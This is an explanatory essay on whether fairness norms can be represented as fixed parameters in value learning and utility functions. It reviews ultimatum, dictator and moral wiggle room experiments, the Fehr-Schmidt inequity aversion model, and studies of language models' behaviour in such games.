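# Representing social norms such as fairness in value learning and agent utility functions

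## The question and the concepts it needs

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that work out what people care about from what they do or say. But much of what people do follows social norms, the informal rules that members of a group expect one another to keep. Fairness is one of the most closely studied norms. People will accept a division of money in one setting and resent the same division in another, which makes it hard to infer what they care about from their choices.

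When two strangers split ten dollars that an experimenter has simply given them, a person who proposes to keep eight looks mean. The payoffs would be the same if the strangers were a seller and a buyer, and the seller named a price that left one side with eight dollars and the other with two. They would also be the same if the proposer had earned the right to make the split by doing better in a quiz.

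Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, tested these settings in the laboratory. When the task was to divide ten dollars and nobody had earned a role, more than 85 per cent of first movers offered the other person at least four dollars. When the task was a sale and the sellers had earned their role in a quiz on current events, fewer than 45 per cent offered that much. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, reports that buyers accepted the lower offers just as readily, with rejections staying at about 10 per cent throughout.

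A machine that watched these choices could draw different conclusions about the people's values. Perhaps sellers care less about equality than people who share a gift. Perhaps everyone cares about following the rules, but selling has different rules. Or perhaps the proposers cared about neither equality nor rules and only guessed how little the other person would accept. All of these explanations fit the choices, but they imply different actions in a setting the machine has not seen.

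### Utility functions and stable preferences

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or action, so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as picking the highest number. The agent need not be selfish, because the function can depend on the agent's own money, other people's money, or how a division came about. As Bicchieri complains, though, game theorists by default use a narrow function that counts only the agent's own outcomes.

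A preference parameter is a number in a utility function that is meant to stay the same for one agent across situations. One example is the weight a person puts on equality, measured by how many dollars they would give up to shrink the gap between two payoffs by one dollar.

Economists usually assume that such parameters are stable because this lets them predict the effects of policies that haven't been tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time, so economists cannot observe directly from past data what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a team of economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then used them to simulate other tax rates. The simulations make sense only if those preferences stay the same when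 the tax changes. An AI system that applies what it learned about people to a new situation relies on the same assumption.

Stable preferences also make the theory testable. A modeller who may adjust the utility function after every experiment can explain any result by adding some envy or altruism. But if a person has a fixed preference for fair outcomes, it should show up in much the same way wherever the same outcomes are available, and an experimenter can check whether it does.

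### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Most of the evidence comes from two simple games. In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, each takes the agreed share, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other. The responder does better by accepting any positive amount than by refusing it. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible, such as one cent out of ten dollars. Experimenters have the players meet only once and anonymously, because in a repeated game even a selfish person might share in the hope of later returns, or refuse a low offer to get higher ones later.

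People do not play this way. Bicchieri summarises the findings as they stood in 2005. In the United States and a number of other countries, the most common and median offers are both 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, and the mean is 30 to 40 per cent. Responders reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time. They do not reject low offers less often when the stake rises from 10 to 100 dollars, and in an Indonesian experiment by Cameron, responders rejected low offers with as much as three months' earnings at stake.

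The refusals show that responders want something besides money. The generous offers are harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer who fears refusal will also be generous. In Hoffman and colleagues' calculation, the proposer picks the offer that maximises the value of what is left, multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts. Suppose an offer of one dollar out of ten has an even chance of being accepted and an offer of five is certain to be accepted. The low offer is then worth half of nine dollars, or $4.50 on average, and the equal split is worth $5, so even a proposer with no interest in fairness should split the money equally.

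The dictator game removes the responder's power to refuse. One player divides the sum and the other receives whatever is left, so a purely self-interested divider would keep everything. The most common gift is zero, though the mean is about 20 per cent. In one set of ten-dollar dictator games, only about a fifth of dividers gave four dollars or more, compared with about 85 per cent when the responder could refuse. When Hoffman and colleagues prevented even the experimenter from learning who had given what, two thirds of 36 dividers gave nothing. So much of the generosity in the ultimatum game depends on the responder's power to refuse, and some of the rest depends on being watched, but some people still give when neither condition is present.

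The word "typical" needs some care with all these figures, because experiments in fifteen small-scale societies produced far more varied play than the usual Western samples. The variation was related to how each society organised its economy. In some groups almost nobody rejected any offer. In Papua New Guinea, according to the economics textbook CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, responders commonly rejected offers of more than half. One explanation it gives is that a large gift creates a debt that may be hard to repay.

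### What counts as a social norm

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect each other to follow and believe they ought to follow. In many places, sharing a windfall equally is such a norm. This definition distinguishes norms from several other things that can produce the same behaviour.

Personal tastes and habits do not depend on what anyone expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of people brushing their teeth in the morning whether or not they think others do. Pay requests, by contrast, can depend on expectations, since someone who would like a salary in line with their education will not ask for it if they expect the employer to pay by seniority.

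A convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, depends on what others do. Once others follow it, a person also has an immediate interest in following it, as is clear with a shared sign language. Complying with a norm usually requires some sacrifice, so a person who expects others to cooperate can be tempted to cheat.

Values are a person's own convictions about what is right or worth having. Someone who gives to charity in secret, and would keep giving even if nobody else gave or approved, acts on a value. Across a whole population, people's values can differ from their beliefs about the norm. In one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

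Laws, finally, are rules that an authority writes down and can amend by decision, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. The norm for how close to stand to someone in conversation, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), is not set by statute, and no legislature could easily change it.

An observer cannot tell whether a group has a norm just by counting how often people do what it prescribes. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their catch. Someone who counted acts of sharing might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though that norm was why they hunted alone.

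A descriptive norm is what people commonly do, while an injunctive norm is a shared judgement of what one ought to do. Bicchieri asked 126 students at Carnegie Mellon University about a ten-dollar dictator game. Nearly 56 per cent expected that keeping everything would be the most common choice, and about 13 per cent expected an equal split. Asked what would be fair, 68 per cent named the equal split and 21 per cent said keeping everything. These last answers are the students' own opinions, which form an injunctive norm only if people know they share them. She then let the students cancel divisions between two other people in an imagined game, as a form of punishment. Their view of what was common predicted whether they would do so, but their view of what was fair did not. It would therefore have been a mistake for a machine to infer the students' moral judgements from these punishments.

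### Inferring values from behaviour

The essay sequence *Value Learning* describes the most ambitious form of value learning as giving an AI system the correct utility function. Writing a utility function by hand is hard even for small tasks such as clearing a table, so researchers have looked for ways to infer it.

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, is the best-known of these. Its setting has three ingredients. A state is the situation a person is in, an action is what they can do there, and a reward function gives a number to each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward. In the version that Rawat and Rust trace through both economics and machine learning, the search amounts to

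θ̂ = arg max over θ of ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ ; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters of the reward function and π(aₜ | sₜ ; θ) is the probability that a person with those parameters would take action aₜ in state sₜ. The symbol ∏ multiplies these probabilities over every choice in the data, and θ̂ is the setting that makes the observed choices most likely. The usual model of choice, called softmax, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. People then mostly take the better option but sometimes do not. Where choices have later consequences, the value of an action includes the rewards it leads to.

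The method works at scale. Google researchers applied it to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Routes are an easy case, though, because preferences probably carry over from one trip to another, as when a cyclist dislikes hills both on the way to work and at the weekend.

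A machine that learns a reward from how people divide money can predict badly if its description of the state leaves out the setting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a proposer can choose only between 5–5 and 8–2, and the reward is the proposer's own dollars minus a weight *w* times the gap between the two payoffs. The equal split is then worth 5 and the unequal one 8 − 6*w*. With borrowed figures of 85 per cent equal splits for the gift and 45 per cent for the sale with an earned role, a softmax choice rule gives *w* as about 0.79 for the gift and 0.47 for the sale. If the state description records only the sums of money, the machine will pool the two settings. Assuming equal numbers of each, it will settle on a weight of about 0.60 and predict 65 per cent equal splits in both, which is off by twenty points in each setting.

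The machine can repair the fit by letting *w* change with the setting. It can also keep a single weight and attach it to departures from a rule, with one rule for gifts and another for sales. Or it could treat offers as reflecting only a guess about what the responder will accept. The data in this example are not enough to determine which repair is right.

More generally, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, demonstrations alone cannot pick out one reward function, because several may lead to the same best behaviour. Researchers therefore add a further criterion, such as preferring the reward that requires them to assume the least beyond the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from uncertain or error-prone people assume that the way those people choose does not change. Members of a group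 whose norms are shifting would violate that assumption.

### Three meanings of "fixed parameter"

Whether an agent's utility function can contain fairness as a fixed parameter depends on what the parameter is supposed to measure.

Fairness might be a fixed weight on outcomes. Each person would then dislike unequal payoffs (economists call this inequity aversion) to the same degree in every situation. A machine that had estimated the weight could write it into a utility function once, without updating it later. Any difference between the gift and the sale would need another explanation, such as what proposers expect responders to accept.

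A person might instead place a fixed weight on following norms, while the norm itself varies by situation. That weight is a willingness to give up money to follow whichever norm applies, usually on condition that others follow it and expect the same in return. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, express this as a material payoff minus a sensitivity *k* times the loss that breaking the norm causes someone. The machine would need to estimate *k*, represent the norm separately, and identify which norm applies without simply inferring it from the behaviour the norm is meant to explain.

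Alternatively, there may be no fixed individual parameter. The apparent weight would then be a by-product of context, other people's expectations and what happens to those who disappoint them. Hoffman and colleagues lean this way when they call concern for others in these games "primarily an expectations phenomenon". To make predictions, such a theory needs a mapping from contexts to choices, but Bicchieri wrote in 2005 that "no such mapping has ever been provided". A machine built on this reading would have to learn the mapping from the community around it and keep learning as the community changed.

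## Fairness as a fixed dislike of unequal outcomes

The simplest way to write fairness into a utility function is to subtract a penalty whenever payoffs are unequal. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) gave this idea its best-known form in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. They wanted a single set of preferences to explain why people share fairly evenly in the ultimatum game but tolerate extremely unequal outcomes in competitive markets.

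### The model and its assumptions

For two players, the utility of a person who receives x while the other player receives y is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The person loses α units of utility for every dollar they are behind, or β for every dollar they are ahead. Suppose two people both have α = 1 and β = 0.25, and one gets eight dollars while the other gets two. The person with two dollars has a utility of 2 − 6 = −4, which is worse than if both had got nothing. The person with eight has a utility of 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, so being ahead lowers their utility only slightly.

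In larger groups, the model averages the gaps between the person and each of the others. It leaves out gaps among the others, so someone with these preferences does not mind inequality that doesn't involve them.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, meaning that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A person with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which seems implausible. A person with a negative β would enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because they would barely change the predicted outcomes of the games.

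There is no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so lowers the other person's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars. This minimum is $2 when α = 1 and $1.25 when α = 4.

### Predictions for the ultimatum and dictator games

Suppose a proposer offers s dollars out of a total of M, where s is less than half. A responder who accepts gets s and ends up M − 2s behind, so accepting is worth s − α(M − 2s). Refusing is worth zero, because both players get nothing and neither is ahead. The responder therefore accepts if s − α(M − 2s) is at least zero, which rearranges to

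s ≥ αM / (1 + 2α)

When $10 is to be divided, the lowest acceptable offer is $2.50 for a responder with α = 0.5, $3.33 for one with α = 1 and $4.44 for one with α = 4. If offers must be in whole dollars, these minimums rise to $3, $4 and $5.

The threshold approaches half the sum as α grows but never reaches it. This makes large values of α hard to measure, since a person who refuses four dollars and accepts five could have any α above 2. The model also cannot explain the responders in Papua New Guinea who refused more than half, because with β below 1 a responder always prefers being ahead to having nothing.

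A proposer who hands over one more dollar loses that dollar but narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2β. The proposer therefore offers an equal split if β is above 1/2, and wants to offer as little as the responder will accept if β is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the proposer is indifferent among all acceptable offers up to an equal split.

Proposers rarely know the responder's α, so Fehr and Schmidt assumed a distribution that fits earlier ultimatum experiments, in which 30 per cent of people have α = 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. A selfish proposer with ten dollars who offers $3.33 to a random member of this population has a 90 per cent chance of acceptance and earns about $6.00 on average. Everyone would accept $4.44, but that offer earns the proposer only $5.56, and offering $2.50 earns $4.50 on average. Even a selfish proposer should therefore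 offer a third of the money.

The model fits the dictator game less well. Because the recipient cannot refuse, the model predicts that a divider with β above 1/2 will give exactly half and everyone else will give nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 per cent gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half and 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt's remedy is to make each extra dollar of advantage reduce utility by more than the last, so that a divider gives until the remaining gap is tolerable. That would fit the data better, but a single number would no longer describe how much a person dislikes being ahead.

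### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

An agent with fixed weights can behave very differently in different situations. Roth and colleagues ran a market game in four countries in which nine proposers each made an offer to one responder, who could accept or reject only the highest offer. In every country, the responder was getting the whole sum within about five or six rounds.

Fehr and Schmidt show that their model predicts this result whatever the players' values of α and β. No single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, because another proposer will offer more, so a proposer who dislikes being behind does better to outbid the others and win some of the money. A machine that watched only these bids therefore could not learn how much the bidders cared about equality.

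A similar argument applies to public-good games, in which each player decides how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. In the final rounds of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of players contributed nothing. When Fehr and Gächter let players pay to punish one another, about 80 per cent contributed everything. A few people with high weights can account for the difference. They are willing to punish free riders, so selfish players contribute to avoid punishment. Under the assumed distribution of weights, a random group of four has a 61 per cent chance of containing a mix of people that can sustain full contributions.

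The model works less well when the payoffs and rules stay the same and only the setting changes, as with the proposers who earned their role in a quiz, because its formula compares every division with an equal one. Fehr and Schmidt justify this for the laboratory because participants arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. Elsewhere, they write, the relevant comparison depends on the social context and is "ultimately an empirical question". A later review, *Social Preferences*, includes merit and luck among the things that affect how people want to distribute money. A modeller could keep α and β fixed and change which division counts as fair, but would then need another way to find out what that division is.

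### Estimates of the two weights

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. The average was 0.467 for α, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean lies between 0.302 and 0.642. For β it was 0.331, with a 95 per cent range of 0.266 to 0.396. These averages give more weight to precise estimates and allow for several estimates coming from one study. Their draft from five months earlier gave means of 0.426 for α and 0.290 for β.

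The averages support the idea that people dislike inequality in both directions, but the estimates vary widely. The median estimate of α was only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates were zero or negative. α was larger than β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. About 58 per cent of the variation in α came from differences between studies and 42 per cent from differences among estimates within the same study, with almost none from sampling error.

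Some of these differences depend on the task. When people simply chose between divisions of money, the average α was about 0.24. In strategic games, where the other player's actions also affected the payoffs, it was about 0.83. According to the threshold formula, a person with the lower α would accept as little as $1.62 out of $10, while a person with the higher α would require at least $3.12. The weight on being ahead fell from about 0.37 in simple choices to 0.23 in games. Nunnari and Pozzi think that α in games may partly measure reciprocity, such as the wish to punish a mean offer.

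The estimates also varied by region. The average β was about 0.48 in southern Europe and 0.28 in both northern Europe and the United States, though some of these groups contained few studies. The estimates did not differ detectably between college students and other adults, or between online participants and those in a laboratory or classroom.

Nunnari and Pozzi also checked for selective publication. Correcting for it lowered the average α to 0.34 and raised the average β to about 0.40, both still clearly above zero. So there is good evidence for some aversion to inequality, but not for a pair of constants that a designer could copy into any agent.

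Averaging creates a further problem even if the estimates are right. An agent with β = 0.331 would give nothing in a dictator game, because its β is below 1/2, but a population with the same average could include many people who give half. A machine that assigned everyone the average β would therefore predict that nobody gives.

### Predicting what one person will do

If α and β are fixed features of a person, measuring them in one game should help predict what that person does in another. Fehr and Schmidt proposed this test, and Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) ran it with students at Royal Holloway, University of London, in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*. They analysed 61 people who each played four games, with £20 at stake in each. The players received no feedback between games, and the experimenters paid them for one game chosen at random.

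The experimenters estimated α from the lowest offer each person would accept in the ultimatum game. To estimate β, they asked each person to choose between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and a series of equal payments to both. Someone who is indifferent between £20 for themselves alone and £12 for each player has 20 − 20β = 12, so β is 0.4. The two weights were unrelated across people, and 23 of the 61 had a larger β than α.

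Blanco and colleagues then used the weights to predict other choices, including those in a two-player public-good game where every pound contributed paid 70 pence to each player. A player who is ahead loses 30 pence for each pound contributed and narrows the gap by a pound, so contributing is worthwhile only if β is above 0.3.

Another game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. If both players cooperated, each got £14. If the first cooperated and the second defected, the second got £17 and the first got £7. Defecting is then worth 17 − 10β to the second player, which again exceeds 14 only if β is below 0.3.

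The table compares the number of people who meet the model's condition for a choice with the number who made that choice. The last two columns show whether these were the same people.

| Choice | Model's condition | People who meet it | People who made the choice | Of those who meet the condition | Of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
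| Contribute nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the first mover cooperates | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

The ultimatum row leaves out two people who offered more than half. The condition for first movers assumes they know how β is distributed among the other players. In the ultimatum and public-good games, people who do not meet the condition may still make the choice, depending on what they expect from others.

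In the first three rows, the totals are close enough that the researchers could not reject the model. But people who met the condition were not significantly more likely to make the predicted choice than people who did not. In the last row, the model's total was far off, but β helped identify who would defect.

A government may need to know only how many people will contribute to a scheme, but an AI assistant that divides costs for one user needs to know what that user will do or accept. If the assistant had measured β for these 61 people and applied the model's rule, it would have expected 20 of them to contribute nothing and been wrong about 13. Pooling the data would not have revealed the problem. When Blanco and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everybody's choices, they got α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, both clearly different from zero.

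The study was small, and a single choice in each role is a noisy measure of a person's preferences, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. Some of the differences were in the predicted direction. But the choices were not random, since people's responses to a cooperative first mover were correlated with their ultimatum offers, their contributions and their own first moves.

The researchers suspect that α and β reflect different motives in different games, such as reciprocity in one and a dislike of inequality in another. A person can have one of these motives strongly without having the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Blanco and colleagues (2006) argued that if individuals do not behave as the model assumes, its success in matching aggregate results remains unexplained.

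About a third of the participants behaved consistently in a way the model does not capture. Nine offered half, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half their money, while eleven did none of these. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these people may have perceived a norm of cooperating and expecting others to cooperate, which some followed and others broke.

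### The dispute over the calibration

In *Experimental economics*, Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked (2010) used research on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that the field needed stricter standards. They pointed out that the ultimatum data did not determine a unique distribution of α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's model, and they accused Fehr and Schmidt of adjusting the weights whenever there were new results to explain.

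In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had never claimed to have found the only distribution that fits. They had chosen one consistent with the ultimatum game data and described their comparison with other games as a crude first test. They did use different numbers in three later papers on contracts, assuming that 60 per cent of people are selfish and 40 per cent have α = 2 and β = 0.6. They explained that using four types of people made the mathematics too tedious. They added that all three papers used the same two types, although the games differed, and that those papers were not meant to test the theory.

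The simplification may be harmless for contracts, but it changes the model's predictions for the ultimatum game. Under the original distribution, a selfish proposer with $10 does best by offering about a third. Under the later one, a near-zero offer has a 60 per cent chance of acceptance and earns the proposer about $6 on average, the same as offering $4, which is always accepted. Real proposers almost never make near-zero offers. A designer who took the later distribution as a measurement of human preferences would therefore poorly predict behaviour in the game that the original distribution was chosen to fit.

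Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour by social norms. They argued that people bring various norms into the laboratory and that the framing of the game triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt answered that this could explain any result, because nobody had listed the norms or said which framing triggers which. This is a serious objection to a theory of norms that leaves these details unspecified, but it also applies to inequity aversion if the modeller may choose a new fair division for each setting.

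Neither side persuaded the other. In a short rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked maintained that nobody had challenged their facts and denied having withdrawn earlier criticisms. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that the model incompletely described people's social preferences. They defended it as a tractable tool for predicting averages and suggesting why one contract works better than another, even when it misdescribes individuals.

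### Artificial agents with α and β

A designer can also use the formula to make an artificial agent dislike inequality, without claiming that the formula describes people accurately. Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added α and β terms to the rewards of reinforcement learning agents. Because rewards in their simulated worlds arrived at different times, each agent compared running records of rewards in which older rewards gradually counted for less.

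In Cleanup, one of these worlds, agents collected apples that grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a river. The β term helped here because it penalised agents that collected apples while others cleaned. In Harvest, another of the worlds, apples grew back more slowly when agents picked too many. The α term helped more there because agents that fell behind learned to fine those that overharvested. Even one such agent in a group of five improved the outcome. The weights were fixed by design, but which one was more useful depended on the problem the group faced.

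More recently, researchers have looked for inequity aversion in language models, which have no explicit α and β terms. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542 for Google's Gemma. The paper describes this as a reversal of the human pattern, with an unusually low α. But its α estimate nearly matches Nunnari and Pozzi's human average, and most of the pairs of human estimates they collected did not have α above β either.

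The α estimate is also hard to reconcile with the behaviour it was estimated from. The paper reports that Gemma accepted any positive offer, whereas a responder with α = 0.454 should refuse anything below about 24 per cent of the sum. The β estimate does imply distinctive behaviour, since a proposer with a β above 1/2 should offer an equal split.

Other experiments raise doubts about whether a fixed weight is the right description. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with four language models that could pay to punish unfair divisions. People punished more as a division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, punished more often than people. Their punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as the split became more unequal. They also generally responded less to cost than people did.

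The models in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also differed. OpenAI's GPT models came closest to the human pattern, DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair divisions at a high rate almost regardless of cost, and Qwen-2.5 rarely punished at all. A very large α could describe DeepSeek-V3's behavior, but a rule that unequal splits deserve punishment at any cost would produce much the same choices.

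## Why equal payoffs can be judged differently

Blanco and colleagues found that a person's α and β measured in one game poorly predict what the same person does in another. But the games had different payoffs, so the weights could still be fixed and the mismatch could come from flawed measurements. A more direct test keeps the payoffs the same and changes something else about the situation.

If a person's utility depends only on who gets how much, with fixed weights, that person must rank two divisions the same way wherever both are available. For example, someone who prefers 5–5 to 6–1 must prefer it regardless of who proposed the division or how the players got their roles. But people do choose differently when only such things change, so either the weights vary with the situation or people care about something besides the final payoffs. Bicchieri points out that an experiment can refute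 the combination of fixed weights and concern only for payoffs without showing which assumption is wrong.

Low offers from sellers do not establish the second premise, since the sellers may only have guessed that buyers would accept less. Dictators and responders give clearer evidence because they do not have to guess what another player will accept.

### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) gave dictators two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each $5. When the dictators knew these payoffs, 74 per cent chose B.

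In another treatment, the dictators knew their own payoffs but not the recipient's. There were two equally likely versions of the game:

| Dictator's choice | Conflicting version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| B | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

A dictator could find out which version applied by clicking a button, at no cost. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 per cent did not click, and that 86 per cent of those took the $6. So about 38 per cent of all dictators took the $6 without checking whether it would cost the recipient $4.

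Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot accommodate both results. When the payoffs are known, A is worth 6 − 5β to the dictator and B is worth 5. Choosing B therefore requires

5 ≥ 6 − 5β, or β ≥ 0.2

A dictator who takes the $6 without looking has an even chance of ending up with 6 − 5β or 6 − β, which is worth 6 − 3β on average. Now suppose a dictator with β above 0.2 looks first. In the conflicting version this person chooses B, worth 5, and in the aligned version A, worth 6 − β. The average is 5.5 − 0.5β. Taking the $6 without looking is at least as good only if

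6 − 3β ≥ 5.5 − 0.5β, or β ≤ 0.2

A dictator with β below 0.2 will take the $6 in either version, so looking makes no difference. The model predicts that everyone who would choose B with full information will click the button, so in the conflicting version the share choosing B should be the same whether or not the information starts out hidden.

In fact it fell from 74 to 37 per cent. Larson and Capra (2009) reproduce these figures from the original study in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. The other 63 per cent took the $6, some after looking and some without, so they must all have a β of at most 0.2. But the 74 per cent in the first treatment must have a β of at least 0.2. Both can be true of a single population only if 37 per cent of its members have a β of exactly 0.2.

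The contradiction remains even if we count only the 38 per cent who took the $6 without looking, since 74 and 38 total more than 100. Bicchieri, citing a 2003 working paper, puts this group at 56 per cent, but in the published figures 56 per cent is the share who did look.

The two treatments involved different people. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) notes that the experiment estimates an effect on a population. The experiment does not track one person's β moving from one side of 0.2 to the other. If the groups were alike, though, at least 37 in every 100 people would have chosen differently in the other treatment.

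Dana and colleagues concluded that many dictators choose the even split mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann and a co-author suggested that some people may instead believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. On that view, their concern for fairness is genuine, but what they think it demands depends on what they know.

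Larson and Capra tested whether the button itself explained the result. Clicking took effort and delayed the payment, and people often judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payoffs and one that did not, so that both choices took the same effort. They also prevented the experimenters from learning who had chosen what. The share choosing the even split fell from 78 per cent with known payoffs to 22 per cent in the conflicting version with hidden payoffs. The study had only 54 participants, including the recipients, but *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect by combining 56 estimates from experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. In these experiments, 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were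 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information. This drop is less than half that in the original experiment, but a fixed β predicts no drop.

### The same offer with different alternatives

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) followed the same people through choices involving chance, where equal opportunities can lead to unequal outcomes. The most common pattern was to favour equal opportunities beforehand and then reverse that choice afterwards.

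Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, changed something that seems even less relevant to a person who cares only about payoffs. In their ultimatum game, the proposer could choose between just two offers. One was always 8–2, with eight for the proposer, and the researchers varied the other. Bicchieri gives the rejection rates for the 8–2 offer:

- 44.4 per cent when the proposer could have offered 5–5
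- 27 per cent when the alternative was 2–8
- 9 per cent when the alternative was 10–0

The payoffs from accepting and refusing were the same in every game. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, accepting is worth 2 − 6α, so a responder should refuse whenever α is above 1/3. To fit the results, 44 per cent of responders would need an α above 1/3 in one game and only 9 per cent in another. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution of α, 70 per cent would refuse in every game.

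Each participant played every version of the game in the same role, so the difference cannot come from comparing different people. At least 35 per cent of the responders must have refused 8–2 when the alternative was 5–5 but accepted it when the alternative was 10–0.

In a 1995 experiment by Blount, responders knew whether an offer came from a person or from a computer that generated offers at random. They refused low offers from people about as often as usual but, Bicchieri reports, rarely refused them from the computer. A fixed dislike of receiving the smaller share would apply equally to both. Bicchieri's explanation for the difference is that nobody expects a random device to follow a norm or thinks it means to be unfair.

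### Working for an unequal split

Most of the dictators in an experiment by Fershtman, Gneezy and List (2012), in *Equity Aversion*, turned down an advantage when they could simply choose it. They could give both players $8 or keep $11 and leave the other with $2, and 72.5 per cent chose the equal split. In Fehr and Schmidt's model this requires

8 ≥ 11 − 9β, or β ≥ 1/3

In another treatment, a contest between the players decided which of the same two divisions applied. Both worked for up to 30 minutes on either questions from a business school admissions test or a tedious exercise in circling the letter *r*. If the dictator did better, the dictator got $11 and the other player $2. Otherwise each got $8. A dictator who preferred the equal split could guarantee it by stopping immediately, so based on the first treatment, about 29 of the 40 dictators would be expected to stop.

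Only two dictators made no effort. On average, the dictators worked for about 23 minutes, compared with 12.5 minutes in the first treatment, where the same tasks had no effect on pay. They got 21.7 answers right on the admissions test, compared with 7.8. Players in both treatments knew that their partners would see their scores, so a wish to avoid embarrassment does not explain the difference.

To test whether the dictators simply liked winning, Fershtman and colleagues reversed the prize, so that the dictator got $11 only by losing. Of the 20 dictators, 16 circled no letters. Their effort evidently depended on the money, and most of them were willing to pursue an unequal division they might have refused to impose directly. Fershtman and colleagues suggest that people follow a norm of equal division when it is the only relevant norm, but prefer a norm that justifies keeping more when one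 is available, as it is in a contest. This too was a comparison between groups, since nobody took part in more than one treatment.

### Could the changes be mistakes?

A defender of fixed weights might reply that people sometimes choose carelessly. A particular kind of carelessness could explain the original result surprisingly well, but chance differences between small groups cannot explain the effect of hidden information, because Vu and colleagues' analysis included so many people.

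Suppose that 74 per cent of dictators have a β between 0.2 and 1, and that they decide at random whether to click the button. Half of them stay uninformed and take the $6, which they prefer to choosing B without looking. The share choosing B in the conflicting version would then fall from 74 to 37 per cent, as Dana and colleagues observed, without any change in β.

Such carelessness would lower a dictator's expected utility in the model. With β = 0.4, looking first is worth 5.3 and taking the $6 without looking is worth 4.8. Vu and colleagues also found evidence consistent with people avoiding information to protect their self-image. But we can't tell from the percentages in the original experiment alone whether dictators wanted an excuse or weren't paying attention.

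Falk and colleagues' results are harder to explain as mistakes. Their responders faced the same two payoffs in each version, and no version had an extra step where they could go wrong. If the chance of a mistake depends on the payoffs, they should have made the same number of mistakes in every version. It is also implausible that Fershtman and colleagues' dictators mistakenly spent twenty minutes answering test questions.

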